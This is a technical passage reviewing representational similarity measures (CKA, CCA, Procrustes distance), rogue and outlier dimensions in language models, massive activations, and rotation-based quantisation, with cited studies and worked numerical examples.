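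Ding and colleagues first compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. As in the layer-matching test, they expected each layer to be close to its counterpart. By projection-weighted CCA, the two seventh layers were further from each other than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, they were closer to each other than the seventh layer was to layers 4 and 10 of its own network. Procrustes distance could be used to distinguish layers that were at least four or five layers apart. Ding and colleagues suspect that CCA fails because it gives too much weight to the weak components, which change most when the initial weights differ.

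Next they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the lowest-variance component, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to tell positive from negative sentences. They counted the damage as detectable by a measure once the distance it gave between the damaged and intact layers exceeded the average distance it gave between networks with different initial weights. The classifier was 80% accurate on the intact layer, and guessing would give 50%.

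| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not detect most of the loss. Projection-weighted CCA did best here, even though its threshold was high because it gave large distances between initial weights.

Both tests rely on intuitions about which changes matter, so Ding and colleagues also used accuracy as the standard. They collected representations that varied in depth, random seed or number of components, and took the most accurate one as a reference. They ranked the others twice, by distance from the reference and by difference in accuracy from it. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for the language models.

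| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights and layer | Question–answer matching | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Initial weights and layer | Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Initial weights and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
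| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Procrustes distance is never the worst of the three measures, while CKA and CCA each come last in several rows. But its average lead is small, and on image networks it tied with CKA (0.30 against 0.31). The results suggest that it is the most consistent of the three, but not the best for every purpose. None of the three predicted accuracy well in the antonym and numerical tests.

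The fine-tuning row also casts doubt on the intuition behind the first test. Its 100 models all started from the same pretrained BERT and performed similarly on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on sentences where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. All three distances partly tracked these differences, even though Ding and colleagues computed them from ordinary sentences. Some of the variation between random seeds therefore reflects differences in how the models behave, and a measure insensitive to all of that variation would not detect them.

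### How strong components dominate CKA

CKA sums the squares of the singular values that Procrustes distance sums directly. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) calculated how this affects the scores when one principal component is replaced with unrelated noise of equal variance. If λₖ is proportional to that component's variance, CKA falls from 1 by about λₖ²/Σλᵢ², while normalised Bures similarity, the cosine of the angular Procrustes distance, falls by about λₖ/Σλᵢ.

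In the two-neuron example, λ is 8 for neuron 1 and 2 for neuron 2. Suppose we replace neuron 2's values with (0.71, −0.71, 0.71, −0.71), which have the same variance and are uncorrelated with both original neurons. Inputs b and d now have identical activations, so no readout can separate them. CKA is still high at 1 − 4/68, or 0.94, while normalised Bures similarity is 1 − 2/10, or 0.80. Cloos and colleagues also convert the angle, which is the arccosine of the Bures similarity, to a score between 0 and 1, which gives 0.59. This score is more sensitive to the loss of weak components because the arccosine is steep near 1.

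Cloos and colleagues tested what a high score guarantees by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it to resemble recordings from monkeys' brains more closely. As they did so, they checked what a linear classifier could read from the adjusted data. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots on a screen. Even when CKA was close to 1, the classifier identified which of the two they were attending to less accurately from the adjusted data than from the recordings.

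Cloos and colleagues found that maximising CKA reproduced the strongest component early and the weaker ones only at very high scores, while maximising the Procrustes score captured the weaker ones much sooner. Random data with the same component variances gave almost the same pattern, so the variances largely account for it. In one dataset, a high Procrustes score also implied a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

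There was no common threshold for a good score either. A Procrustes score of 0.5 could be enough for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8. Because the researchers built their data to maximise each score, the experiment shows that data can reach a high CKA while lacking the relevant information, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

### How one distant input can decide the score

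A single input can dominate CKA just as a single direction can. (Outlying coordinates, where one neuron has extreme values for many inputs, are a different problem.) Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a layer with a copy in which some inputs had all moved in the same direction. If only one input x̂ moves, and it moves very far, their theorem says that linear CKA approaches

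(1/(n − 1)) × (‖x̂‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

D is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², which estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. In the diamond, moving b far away lowers CKA to 0.16, even though the other three inputs don't move. For 10,000 inputs with an effective dimension of 100, moving one input of average length can lower CKA to about 0.001.

This happens because the moved input's dot product with itself grows with the square of its distance. After centring, the copy's table of dot products contains little except the contrast between that input and all the others. If the same input is distant in both layers, it pushes CKA towards 1, however differently the layers represent the other inputs. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the late layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs.

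Shifting the representations of a whole class of inputs can also lower CKA without affecting a classifier. If one class moves parallel to the boundary between two classes, the same boundary still separates them with the same margins. The next layer's output doesn't change if its weights are orthogonal to the shift. Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that raised or lowered CKA considerably with little change in the networks' behaviour.

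Their work inspired an experiment in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026). The researchers moved 2% of the inputs in random directions, in one test with 1,000 random points and another with 10,000 activations from an image-classifying transformer. In both tests, CKA fell almost to zero as those inputs moved farther, even though the other 98% stayed in place.

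Soares and colleagues propose measures that count comparisons instead of adding up dot products. Their triplet similarity index is the share of triplets for which two layers agree on whether input A is closer to B or to C. Their quadruplet index is the share of quadruplets for which the layers agree on whether A is closer to B than C is to D. A displaced input can alter only the comparisons that include it. If 20 of 1,000 inputs are displaced and the rest stay in place, 94% of triplets contain no displaced input, so the triplet index can't fall below 0.94. Both indices ignore rotation and uniform scaling, as CKA does, so a difference in invariance doesn't explain their robustness.

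Ordinal measures miss changes that preserve the order of the distances. Reducing neuron 1's values by 10% leaves that order unchanged in the diamond, so both indices remain at 1. This matters less with many inputs, because under suitable conditions the order of their distances then determines their arrangement up to rotation, shift and uniform scaling. The triplet index can also miss changes in the relative sizes of distant clusters. For four points on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D large, moving the last point to D + 1 leaves the triplet index at 1 but reduces the quadruplet index to 1/3.

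### High scores from too few inputs

CKA compares tables of dot products between inputs' activations, including each input's dot product with itself. These diagonal entries are always positive, so they agree to some extent even between unrelated layers. Suppose two layers each have p neurons with independent random activations, and we compare them on n inputs. Each diagonal entry is then about p, while the other entries have random signs and are about √p in size. The squared diagonal entries sum to about np², and the squared off-diagonal entries sum to about n²p. When neurons greatly outnumber inputs, the diagonal dominates, so both tables are roughly p times the identity matrix and their cosine similarity is close to 1.

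Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the CKA of random matrices. Rearranged, it is

√(p₁/(p₁ + n + 1)) × √(p₂/(p₂ + n + 1))

If both layers have as many neurons as there are inputs, the score for unrelated layers is about 0.5. If they have ten times as many, it is about 0.91.

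The problem is severe in neuroscience, where collecting responses is expensive. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with human brain recordings, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) for 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) for 1,854. They also shuffled the recordings so that responses no longer matched the images. For fMRI, uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher with the correct pairing than with the shuffled one, and for MEG the two scores were equal. A corrected version gave about zero for shuffled and random data, and small positive scores for correctly paired fMRI. Only the corrected scores reproduced the known pattern in which early visual areas resemble early network layers.

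The correction averages only over sets of distinct inputs. Let K̃ and L̃ be the two tables of dot products with zeros on their diagonals, and let 1 be a column of n ones. The numerator of CKA becomes

(1/(n(n − 3))) × [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − (2/(n − 2)) × 1ᵀK̃L̃1]

The trace adds up the products of corresponding entries, and the other two terms do the centring. Debiased CKA also uses this formula in its denominator, to compare each layer with itself. Its scores can be slightly negative when two layers are unrelated.

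Debiased CKA still has some bias. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that neither CKA nor squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. Another bias arises when the recorded neurons are a sample from a larger population. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that the denominator of debiased CKA compares each layer with itself and so pairs neurons with themselves, which makes the denominator too large and the score too low. This second bias matters for brain recordings, but much less for an artificial network whose neurons are all available.

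Xiong and colleagues instead measure the distance between the two centred tables, after dividing each by its number of neurons. Excluding repeated inputs and repeated neurons gives an unbiased estimator of the squared distance. Its variance is at most proportional to d²ε + ε², where d is the true distance and ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂. Adding inputs therefore helps little once the number of neurons is the main limit. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on the overall scale of the activations.

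Finite-sample bias gives wider networks higher scores, which can produce a false trend. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) re-examined the claim that networks become more alike as they grow, even when some process images and others text. They shuffled the inputs of one network many times and used a high quantile of the resulting scores as the new zero. They did the same for the best score over all pairs of layers, since deeper networks have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. The trend in CKA largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours remained.

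Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that calibrating the best score over layers can itself remove the trend with model size. For the LLaMA-1 language models, this calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at middle depth or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA with language-model size kept its sign. So it is still unclear whether networks converge on a common overall geometry.

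### When distances change but function does not

Rotation invariance can be the wrong choice even with unlimited inputs. Rotation-invariant measures ignore differences that matter for studying what a ReLU layer itself computes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, found that these measures can also count differences that should be ignored.

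Their simplest example is a layer of four ReLU neurons that represents directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. For any choice of the first neuron's preferred direction, φ, a linear readout recovers the stimulus exactly by multiplying each preferred direction by its neuron's response and adding the results.

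If φ is 0, stimuli at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees each activate one neuron, and the dot product between any two different stimuli is zero. If φ is 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two neurons at 0.71. Neighbouring stimuli share one of those neurons, so their dot product is 0.5. Rotations preserve dot products, so no rotation can turn one code into the other.

CKA between the two codes is 0.82 for these four stimuli but about 0.94 when the stimuli cover the whole circle evenly, so the four stimuli exaggerate the difference. But both codes support exactly the same performance on any task that treats all directions alike. This equivalence no longer holds if some directions have a special meaning, for example if a task depends on whether an object is upright.

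Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that such a symmetry leaves the table of dot products unchanged only if transforming the stimuli has the same effect as applying one fixed rotation to all the activations. Many nonlinear codes don't satisfy this condition. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated versions of a handwritten character. The networks' reconstruction error was unrelated to the angle at which their neurons' preferred orientations settled (r = 0.03), but CKA between pairs of networks fell sharply as the difference between their angles grew (r = −0.91).

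The effect shrinks as more neurons cover the circle, provided their responses stay equally broad. The cosine similarity between two stimuli can vary with φ by up to 0.5 with four neurons and by about 0.1 with eight. More neurons don't always help, because training can leave few distinct neurons. In networks with 15 neurons, noisy training sometimes aligned them into four groups, and a penalty on activity could silence all but four.

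Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't consider the dependence on φ a flaw in every case. Someone studying whether individual neurons represent single stimuli would want to distinguish φ = 0 from φ = 45 degrees. But a lower CKA is misleading for someone who only wants to know whether two networks perform the same function. Correcting for the dependence on φ requires knowing the symmetry of the stimuli, which is often difficult with natural data.

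### Checks on a similarity score

A second measure with different invariances helps show how two layers differ. If there are plenty of inputs and CCA is high but CKA is low, the layers may contain similar patterns at different strengths. Neuron matching, which allows reordering but not rotation, tests whether the similarity extends to individual neurons.

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 language models of about 7 billion parameters using four measures, all invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. The Spearman correlation between the measures' rankings of model pairs averaged 0.35 on common-sense questions and 0.65 on programming problems, where the comparison included two more models. Measures with the same invariances can therefore agree more on some inputs than on others. Varying the weighting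 is also useful. For example, recomputing the score without the most distant inputs tests whether a few of them determine it.

An untrained network with the same architecture provides a baseline for how much similarity exists before learning. A score of 0.6 would mean little if the untrained network already reached 0.6. Shuffling the inputs doesn't provide this baseline, because it removes the correspondence between inputs that an untrained network retains. When Soares and colleagues compared a vision transformer at successive stages of training with its final state, their indices rose from near 0.5, the value for unrelated data, to 1.

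For CKA, a debiased estimator is the safer default, especially when layers differ in width or neurons outnumber inputs. Researchers should report which estimator they used and the number of inputs. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 variants of CKA in the code of five earlier studies that gave widely different scores for the same two datasets.

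## Rogue dimensions and cosine similarity

CKA and Procrustes distance compare whole layers. To compare two activation vectors, such as those of two words, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. A dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity also splits into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

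For u = (10, 1, 0, 0) and v = (10, 0, 1, 0), the dot product is 100 and both lengths are √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or about 0.99. The first coordinate contributes the entire dot product, so without that coordinate the cosine is 0. If the first coordinate is near 10 for every input, almost any two inputs will have a cosine close to 1, whatever else they have in common.

### Anisotropy

The anisotropy of a language model's layer is the expected cosine similarity between the layer's activations for two randomly drawn tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It is 0 if the activations are spread evenly over all directions and close to 1 if they all lie in a narrow cone.

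The cosine similarity of two activation vectors is û · v̂, where û and v̂ are the vectors scaled to length 1. When the tokens are drawn independently, its expected value is ‖E[û]‖², the squared length of the average unit vector. Coordinate i contributes (E[ûᵢ])² to this total, so a coordinate contributes a lot when it has the same sign for most tokens and is large compared with the rest of the vector. Rotating the axes changes how much each coordinate contributes to the anisotropy but doesn't change the anisotropy itself.

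### A few coordinates that dominate the score

*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured these contributions in four language models: GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet. Each has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per layer. They sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and averaged each coordinate's term over the pairs. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each model and two older methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, that assign each word one fixed vector.

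| Model | Layer | Anisotropy | Share from top coordinate | Share from second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 0.1% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 9.6% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. Removing the top five coordinates reduced anisotropy to 0.25 or less in every layer of all four models, so the narrow cone is a property of a few coordinates rather than the whole space.

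Cosine similarity can still be useful when its average is high, because an offset shared by all tokens could raise every score and still leave the most similar pairs on top. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also tested what makes the scores vary. They computed the cosines of the same pairs with and without the top coordinates, then squared the correlation between the two sets to get the share of variance in the original scores that the remaining coordinates explain. With one coordinate removed, this share was 0.028 in XLNet's last layer and 0.046 in BERT's layer 11. In GPT-2's last layer, it was 0.819 with one coordinate removed and 0.232 with three removed. In these layers, the pairs with the highest scores are mostly those that agree on one to three of the 768 coordinates.

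The published figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical in every transformer layer, so one column is probably a copying error. The 0.232 may therefore be the result of removing either three or five coordinates.

A shared offset also affects some cosines more than others, because its contribution depends on the lengths of the vectors. The vectors (10, 5, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 5, 0) have a cosine of 100/125, or 0.80, compared with 0.99 for the first pair, although both pairs share only a first coordinate of 10. The offset doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other. In BERT's last layer, Euclidean distances computed without the highest-variance coordinate still explained 99% of the variation in the original distances, while cosines computed without the coordinate that contributed most to them explained only 21% of the variation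 in the original cosines.

### Do these coordinates matter to the model?

If a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity, they might also dominate the model's computation, in which case the scores would summarize it fairly. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting each coordinate in each of the last four layers to zero, one at a time, and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ, and averaged it over 10,000 predictions.

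In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch between a coordinate's contribution to cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. Removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary coordinate did, but not in proportion to its share of the cosine similarity.

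A huge coordinate can have little effect on a language model's predictions because of how the model computes them in its last step. The model scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the last layer's coordinates, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If a coordinate has nearly the same weight for every token, setting it to zero shifts all the scores by almost the same amount, which has little effect on the probabilities. Cosine similarity, however, depends on the coordinate's size and not on these weights.

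The rogue dimensions carry some information, mostly about position and punctuation. In all four models, they took distinctive values for the first token of the input, for full stops, or for both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine between two first tokens was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. In RoBERTa, the average for tokens elsewhere was 0.56.

### Outliers that BERT cannot do without

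*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It looks for coordinates with extreme parameters in LayerNorm, the last step of each BERT layer. LayerNorm ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned scale and adding a learned constant. In BERT-base, two coordinates have both parameters at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers. Setting these parameters to zero, which changes 48 numbers in a model of over 100 million, raised the loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing the same parameters for two random coordinates raised it to 2.31. In RoBERTa, zeroing the extreme coordinates' parameters raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

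Kovaleva and colleagues disabled a coordinate in all layers at once, while Timkey and van Schijndel disabled it in one late layer at a time. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's two outliers in only the last layer, the model still worked. Disabling them in the last two layers gave a loss of 2.67, and the loss kept rising as earlier layers were included. A likely reason is that a later layer's LayerNorm can restore a constant lost in an earlier layer, but not if its own parameters are also zero. This is consistent with the results for XLNet, where disabling two coordinates in every layer raised the loss from 5.2 to 8.4, although the model's dominant coordinate hardly matters in the final layer.

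The studies also chose their coordinates differently, one by extreme parameters and the other by contribution to cosine similarity, so they did not always test the same ones. They roughly agree on GPT-2. Disabling one coordinate in all layers raised GPT-2's loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six made the model useless.

Damage from zeroing a coordinate doesn't prove that the coordinate holds information about the input. Kovaleva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on specific tasks). Disabling both outliers after fine-tuning lowered its score on a test of sentence similarity by 44 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered that score by 1.6 points, and no score on the nine measures fell by more than 2.9. The model could learn to do without the two coordinates, even though its existing weights depended on them.

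### Massive activations

Larger language models contain even more extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single value above 100 that is at least roughly 1,000 times the median size in its layer. LLaMA2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, has up to four per text. They occur in residual-stream coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

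Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced these values in two ways, at the layer where they first appear. Setting all four to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to infinity and cut its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting each to its average over 100 texts changed neither figure by more than 0.01. The model needs these values, but they act like a constant term in an equation: they are nearly the same for every text, so they carry almost no information about it.

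This helps reconcile the earlier findings, because a coordinate can be essential to the model and still useless for judging whether two inputs are alike. Zeroing the coordinate measures how much later layers depend on its usual value, but a similarity score should depend on how its value differs between inputs. Replacing the coordinate with its mean separates these two roles because it keeps the usual value and removes the differences.

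Massive activations differ from rogue dimensions in that they occur at only a handful of tokens, whereas a rogue dimension can be extreme for most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in LLaMA2-7B that were large across many tokens, and these did not include 1415 or 2533, where the massive activations occur.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream, where they stay through the middle layers until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The early block multiplies two linear functions of its input, so its output grows with the square of the input's component along one trigger direction. Over 98% of vocabulary items triggered massive activations when they came first in the text.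 *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models (2026)* narrows the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input, which has to pass a threshold.

After the spike, first tokens have cosine similarities close to 1 with each other, whatever the words are. A researcher who includes them in a sample is comparing nearly identical vectors.

A model can perform well without the spikes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalisation. An extra normalisation step at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and replacing the normalisation with a bounded elementwise function cut it to 153. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8 and 10.0 respectively.

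### Outlier dimensions in current models

Newer models still have rogue dimensions. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for them in the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its median size over 50,000 texts fell within the top 1% of all activations in the layer. They then measured how often each model predicted the next token correctly when intact, with the outliers set to zero, and with all other coordinates set to zero.

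| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-12b | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| mistral-7b | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| llama3-8b | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| olmo2-13b | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| qwen-14b | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| stable-12b | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| gemma-9b | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
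| opt-13b | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |

Removing as many random coordinates as there were outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In most of the models, the outliers raise the scores of common tokens such as "the" and "in". With only its 36 outlier coordinates left, pythia-12b predicted 195 different tokens instead of 7,504. When the full model correctly favours a common token, those 36 coordinates contribute about as much to the token's score as the other 5,084 together.

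In opt-13b, by contrast, the four outliers are the most extreme of all, but their contributions to the scores add up to almost nothing. Its results resemble those for GPT-2. A coordinate's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance, which has to be tested in each model.

Outliers also distort similarity more in some models than in others. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models (2026)*, the largest coordinate held about 9% of a layer's variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% between models, and the top five held about 19%. These shares are moderate compared with XLNet's, but an average coordinate out of 4,096 would hold 0.02%. *Model Internal Sleuthing (2025)* reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, whereas Sun, Canziani and colleagues found spikes in Llama 3 8B for nearly every first token. The two Llama results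 may differ because of the choice of tokens, since a sample without first tokens would miss most spikes.

Outliers can affect some results much more than others from the same data. *Everyone Was Right (2026)* divides the structure of a model's activations for words into shares due to the word, its part of speech and the interaction between them. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, putting all coordinates on the same scale lowered the part-of-speech share from 0.124 to 0.086 but barely changed the interaction share, which went from 0.238 to 0.242.

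### A dominant direction that lies near an axis

It is tempting to blame these distortions on the choice of axes, but rotation preserves every angle and therefore every cosine. The example can be rotated with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign:

H = ½ × [1 1 1 1; 1 −1 1 −1; 1 1 −1 −1; 1 −1 −1 1]

Semicolons separate the rows. The vector u = (10, 1, 0, 0) becomes (5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5), and v = (10, 0, 1, 0) becomes (5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5). Their cosine is still 0.99, but the four coordinates now contribute 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to it. No coordinate looks rogue any more, but the score is as uninformative as before.

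The distortion comes from a dominant direction, which exists whatever axes are used. This direction also lies almost exactly along one of the network's own axes, possibly because of the optimizer. In XLNet, one coordinate supplies 99.6% of the expected cosine. If the dominant direction were spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, each would supply about 0.13%.

### Four corrections

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four ways of correcting for rogue dimensions. They tested each by how well the similarities between words agreed with human ratings, averaged over four sets of word pairs. For each word, they averaged the activations from 200 to 500 sentences.

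| Correction | What it does | Same result on any axes? | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | Subtracts the mean vector | Yes | Better in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet |
| Removing top principal components | Centres, then deletes the 7 directions of greatest variance | Yes | Generally better, but still poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa |
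| Standardisation | Centres, then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation | No | Best overall, with gains everywhere except BERT's early layers |
| Ranking | Replaces the values in each vector with their ranks | No | Better in all layers, though often by less than the two methods above |

Centring removes the offset that makes a layer anisotropic, but it doesn't change each coordinate's variance. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, one to three coordinates vary so much that they still dominate cosine similarity after centring. CKA has the same weakness because it centres the data but gives high-variance directions more weight.

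Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers of these models lose general information about word meaning. After standardisation, the later layers agreed with human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. The later layers still contained the information, but the rogue dimensions had masked it in the cosine similarities.

Standardisation works only because the dominant direction lies near an axis. If the native coordinates are uncorrelated and one has an enormous variance, dividing each by its standard deviation puts them all on the same scale. But after a rotation by a Hadamard matrix, every new coordinate mixes all the old ones in equal parts, so each has the average of the old variances. Standardisation then divides every coordinate by the same number, which doesn't change cosine similarity, so only the centring has any effect. Likewise, standardising the two-neuron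 diamond on its native axes turns it into a square, but after the 45-degree rotation both coordinates have a variance of 1.25, so it stays a diamond.

Ranking depends on the axes too. A single coordinate, however large, can at most rank first in both vectors, which adds about 3/d to the rank correlation of d-dimensional vectors, or about 0.004 when d is 768. Ranking is much less effective at suppressing a dominant direction spread over all the coordinates. Such a direction typically raises half of the coordinates and lowers the other half, and the halves are the same for every input. If it is strong enough, the raised half takes the upper ranks in every vector and the lowered half takes the lower ranks, so two otherwise unrelated vectors have a rank correlation of about 0.75.

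Deleting principal components has the same effect whichever axes are used, because the directions of greatest variance rotate with the data. But someone has to choose how many to delete. For RoBERTa's last layer, deleting one worked better than deleting seven, and for GPT-2's last layer no number gave a significant improvement. Whitening, which CCA uses, doesn't depend on the axes either, but it amplifies weak directions that may be noise.

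For a model on its native axes, standardisation is a sensible first choice if the sample doesn't include massive activations. If 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 in some coordinate and the rest are near zero, the standard deviation is about 100. Dividing by it nearly erases the coordinate's variation among ordinary tokens, while the large values remain about ten standard deviations from the mean. It is better to exclude first tokens and other tokens with massive activations before computing the mean and standard deviation.

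### Rotating the outliers away

The difference between a dominant direction and a dominant coordinate matters in quantisation, which makes models smaller and faster by rounding weights and activations to a few allowed values. Four bits allow 16 values. The largest entry in a vector usually determines the spacing between them, so one outlier makes the rounding coarser for every other coordinate. With levels from −7 to 7, the spacing for the vector (10, 1, 0, 0) is 1.43, and any entry smaller than 0.71 in magnitude rounds to zero. On the rotated axes, the vector's largest entry is 5.5, so the spacing is only 0.79.

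Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used this in *QuaRot* to quantise all of a model's weights and activations to four bits. They rotated the residual stream with a Hadamard matrix whose signs were partly randomised. By the theorem from *SliceGPT*, this rotation leaves the model's outputs unchanged before rounding. Changing the incoming weights cannot rotate the MLP neurons, so *QuaRot* rotates them while the model runs and undoes the rotation in the next weight matrix. In LLaMA2-70B, four-bit rounding raised perplexity by at most 0.47 and kept 99% of the accuracy on the test tasks.

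Rotated versions of a model are equivalent until their values are rounded. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, as a ReLU does, so it does not commute with rotation. *SpinQuant* reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks after rounding differed by up to 13 points between random rotations. The method learns a good rotation instead of drawing one at random, and its four-bit LLaMA-2 7B came within 2.9 points of the unrounded model.

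Using a rotation to spread an outlier across coordinates fails if the outlier is too large. *SignRot* (Gim, Kim et al., 2026) describes a token in LLaMA2-7B for which one of 11,008 MLP neurons has a value of 1,510. A Hadamard rotation turns this into +14.4 in half of the coordinates and −14.4 in the other half, while the other neurons' contribution has a standard deviation of about 0.55. The rotated values therefore form two narrow clusters, and most of the values allowed by rounding fall in the wide gap between them. This happens when one neuron's squared value exceeds the sum of all the others' squared values. *SignRot* flips the signs of half the rotated coordinates so that the outlier adds +14.4 to all of them, then lets the rounding scale start from a shifted zero. In LLaMA3-70B, this lowered QuaRot's perplexity from 6.16 to 5.88.

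Rotation can also reduce accuracy. Some number formats give each small group of coordinates its own scale, so an outlier affects the rounding only within its group. *FLAMIA (2026)* tested two four-bit formats on data with outliers and measured accuracy by the cosine between the exact and rounded outputs. Rotation raised the cosine from 0.749 to 0.816 for MXFP4, which has the coarser scale, but lowered it from 0.937 to 0.857 for NVFP4, which has a separate scale for every 16 numbers. *TORQUE (2026)* points out that storing a few outliers at higher precision before the rotation can work better than spreading them across coordinates.

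A rotated model is a useful test case for studying representations. It has the same outputs as the original, and its residual-stream activations have the same cosines and CKA scores. But it would have few or no outlier dimensions, and standardising its activations would correct much less than in the original.

### When training leaves the scale free

Cosine similarity can also mislead when there are no outliers. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems, which learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Doubling a coordinate in all the user vectors and halving it in all the item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items.

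Whether this matters depends on the training objective. One common objective penalises only the size of the predictions, which these scalings don't change, so the cosines depend on an arbitrary choice of scaling. In one extreme case, an allowed scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero. Another objective penalises the user and item vectors separately. This fixes the scale of each coordinate and leaves only rotations free, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues note that even these cosines may not be the best measure of similarity in meaning.

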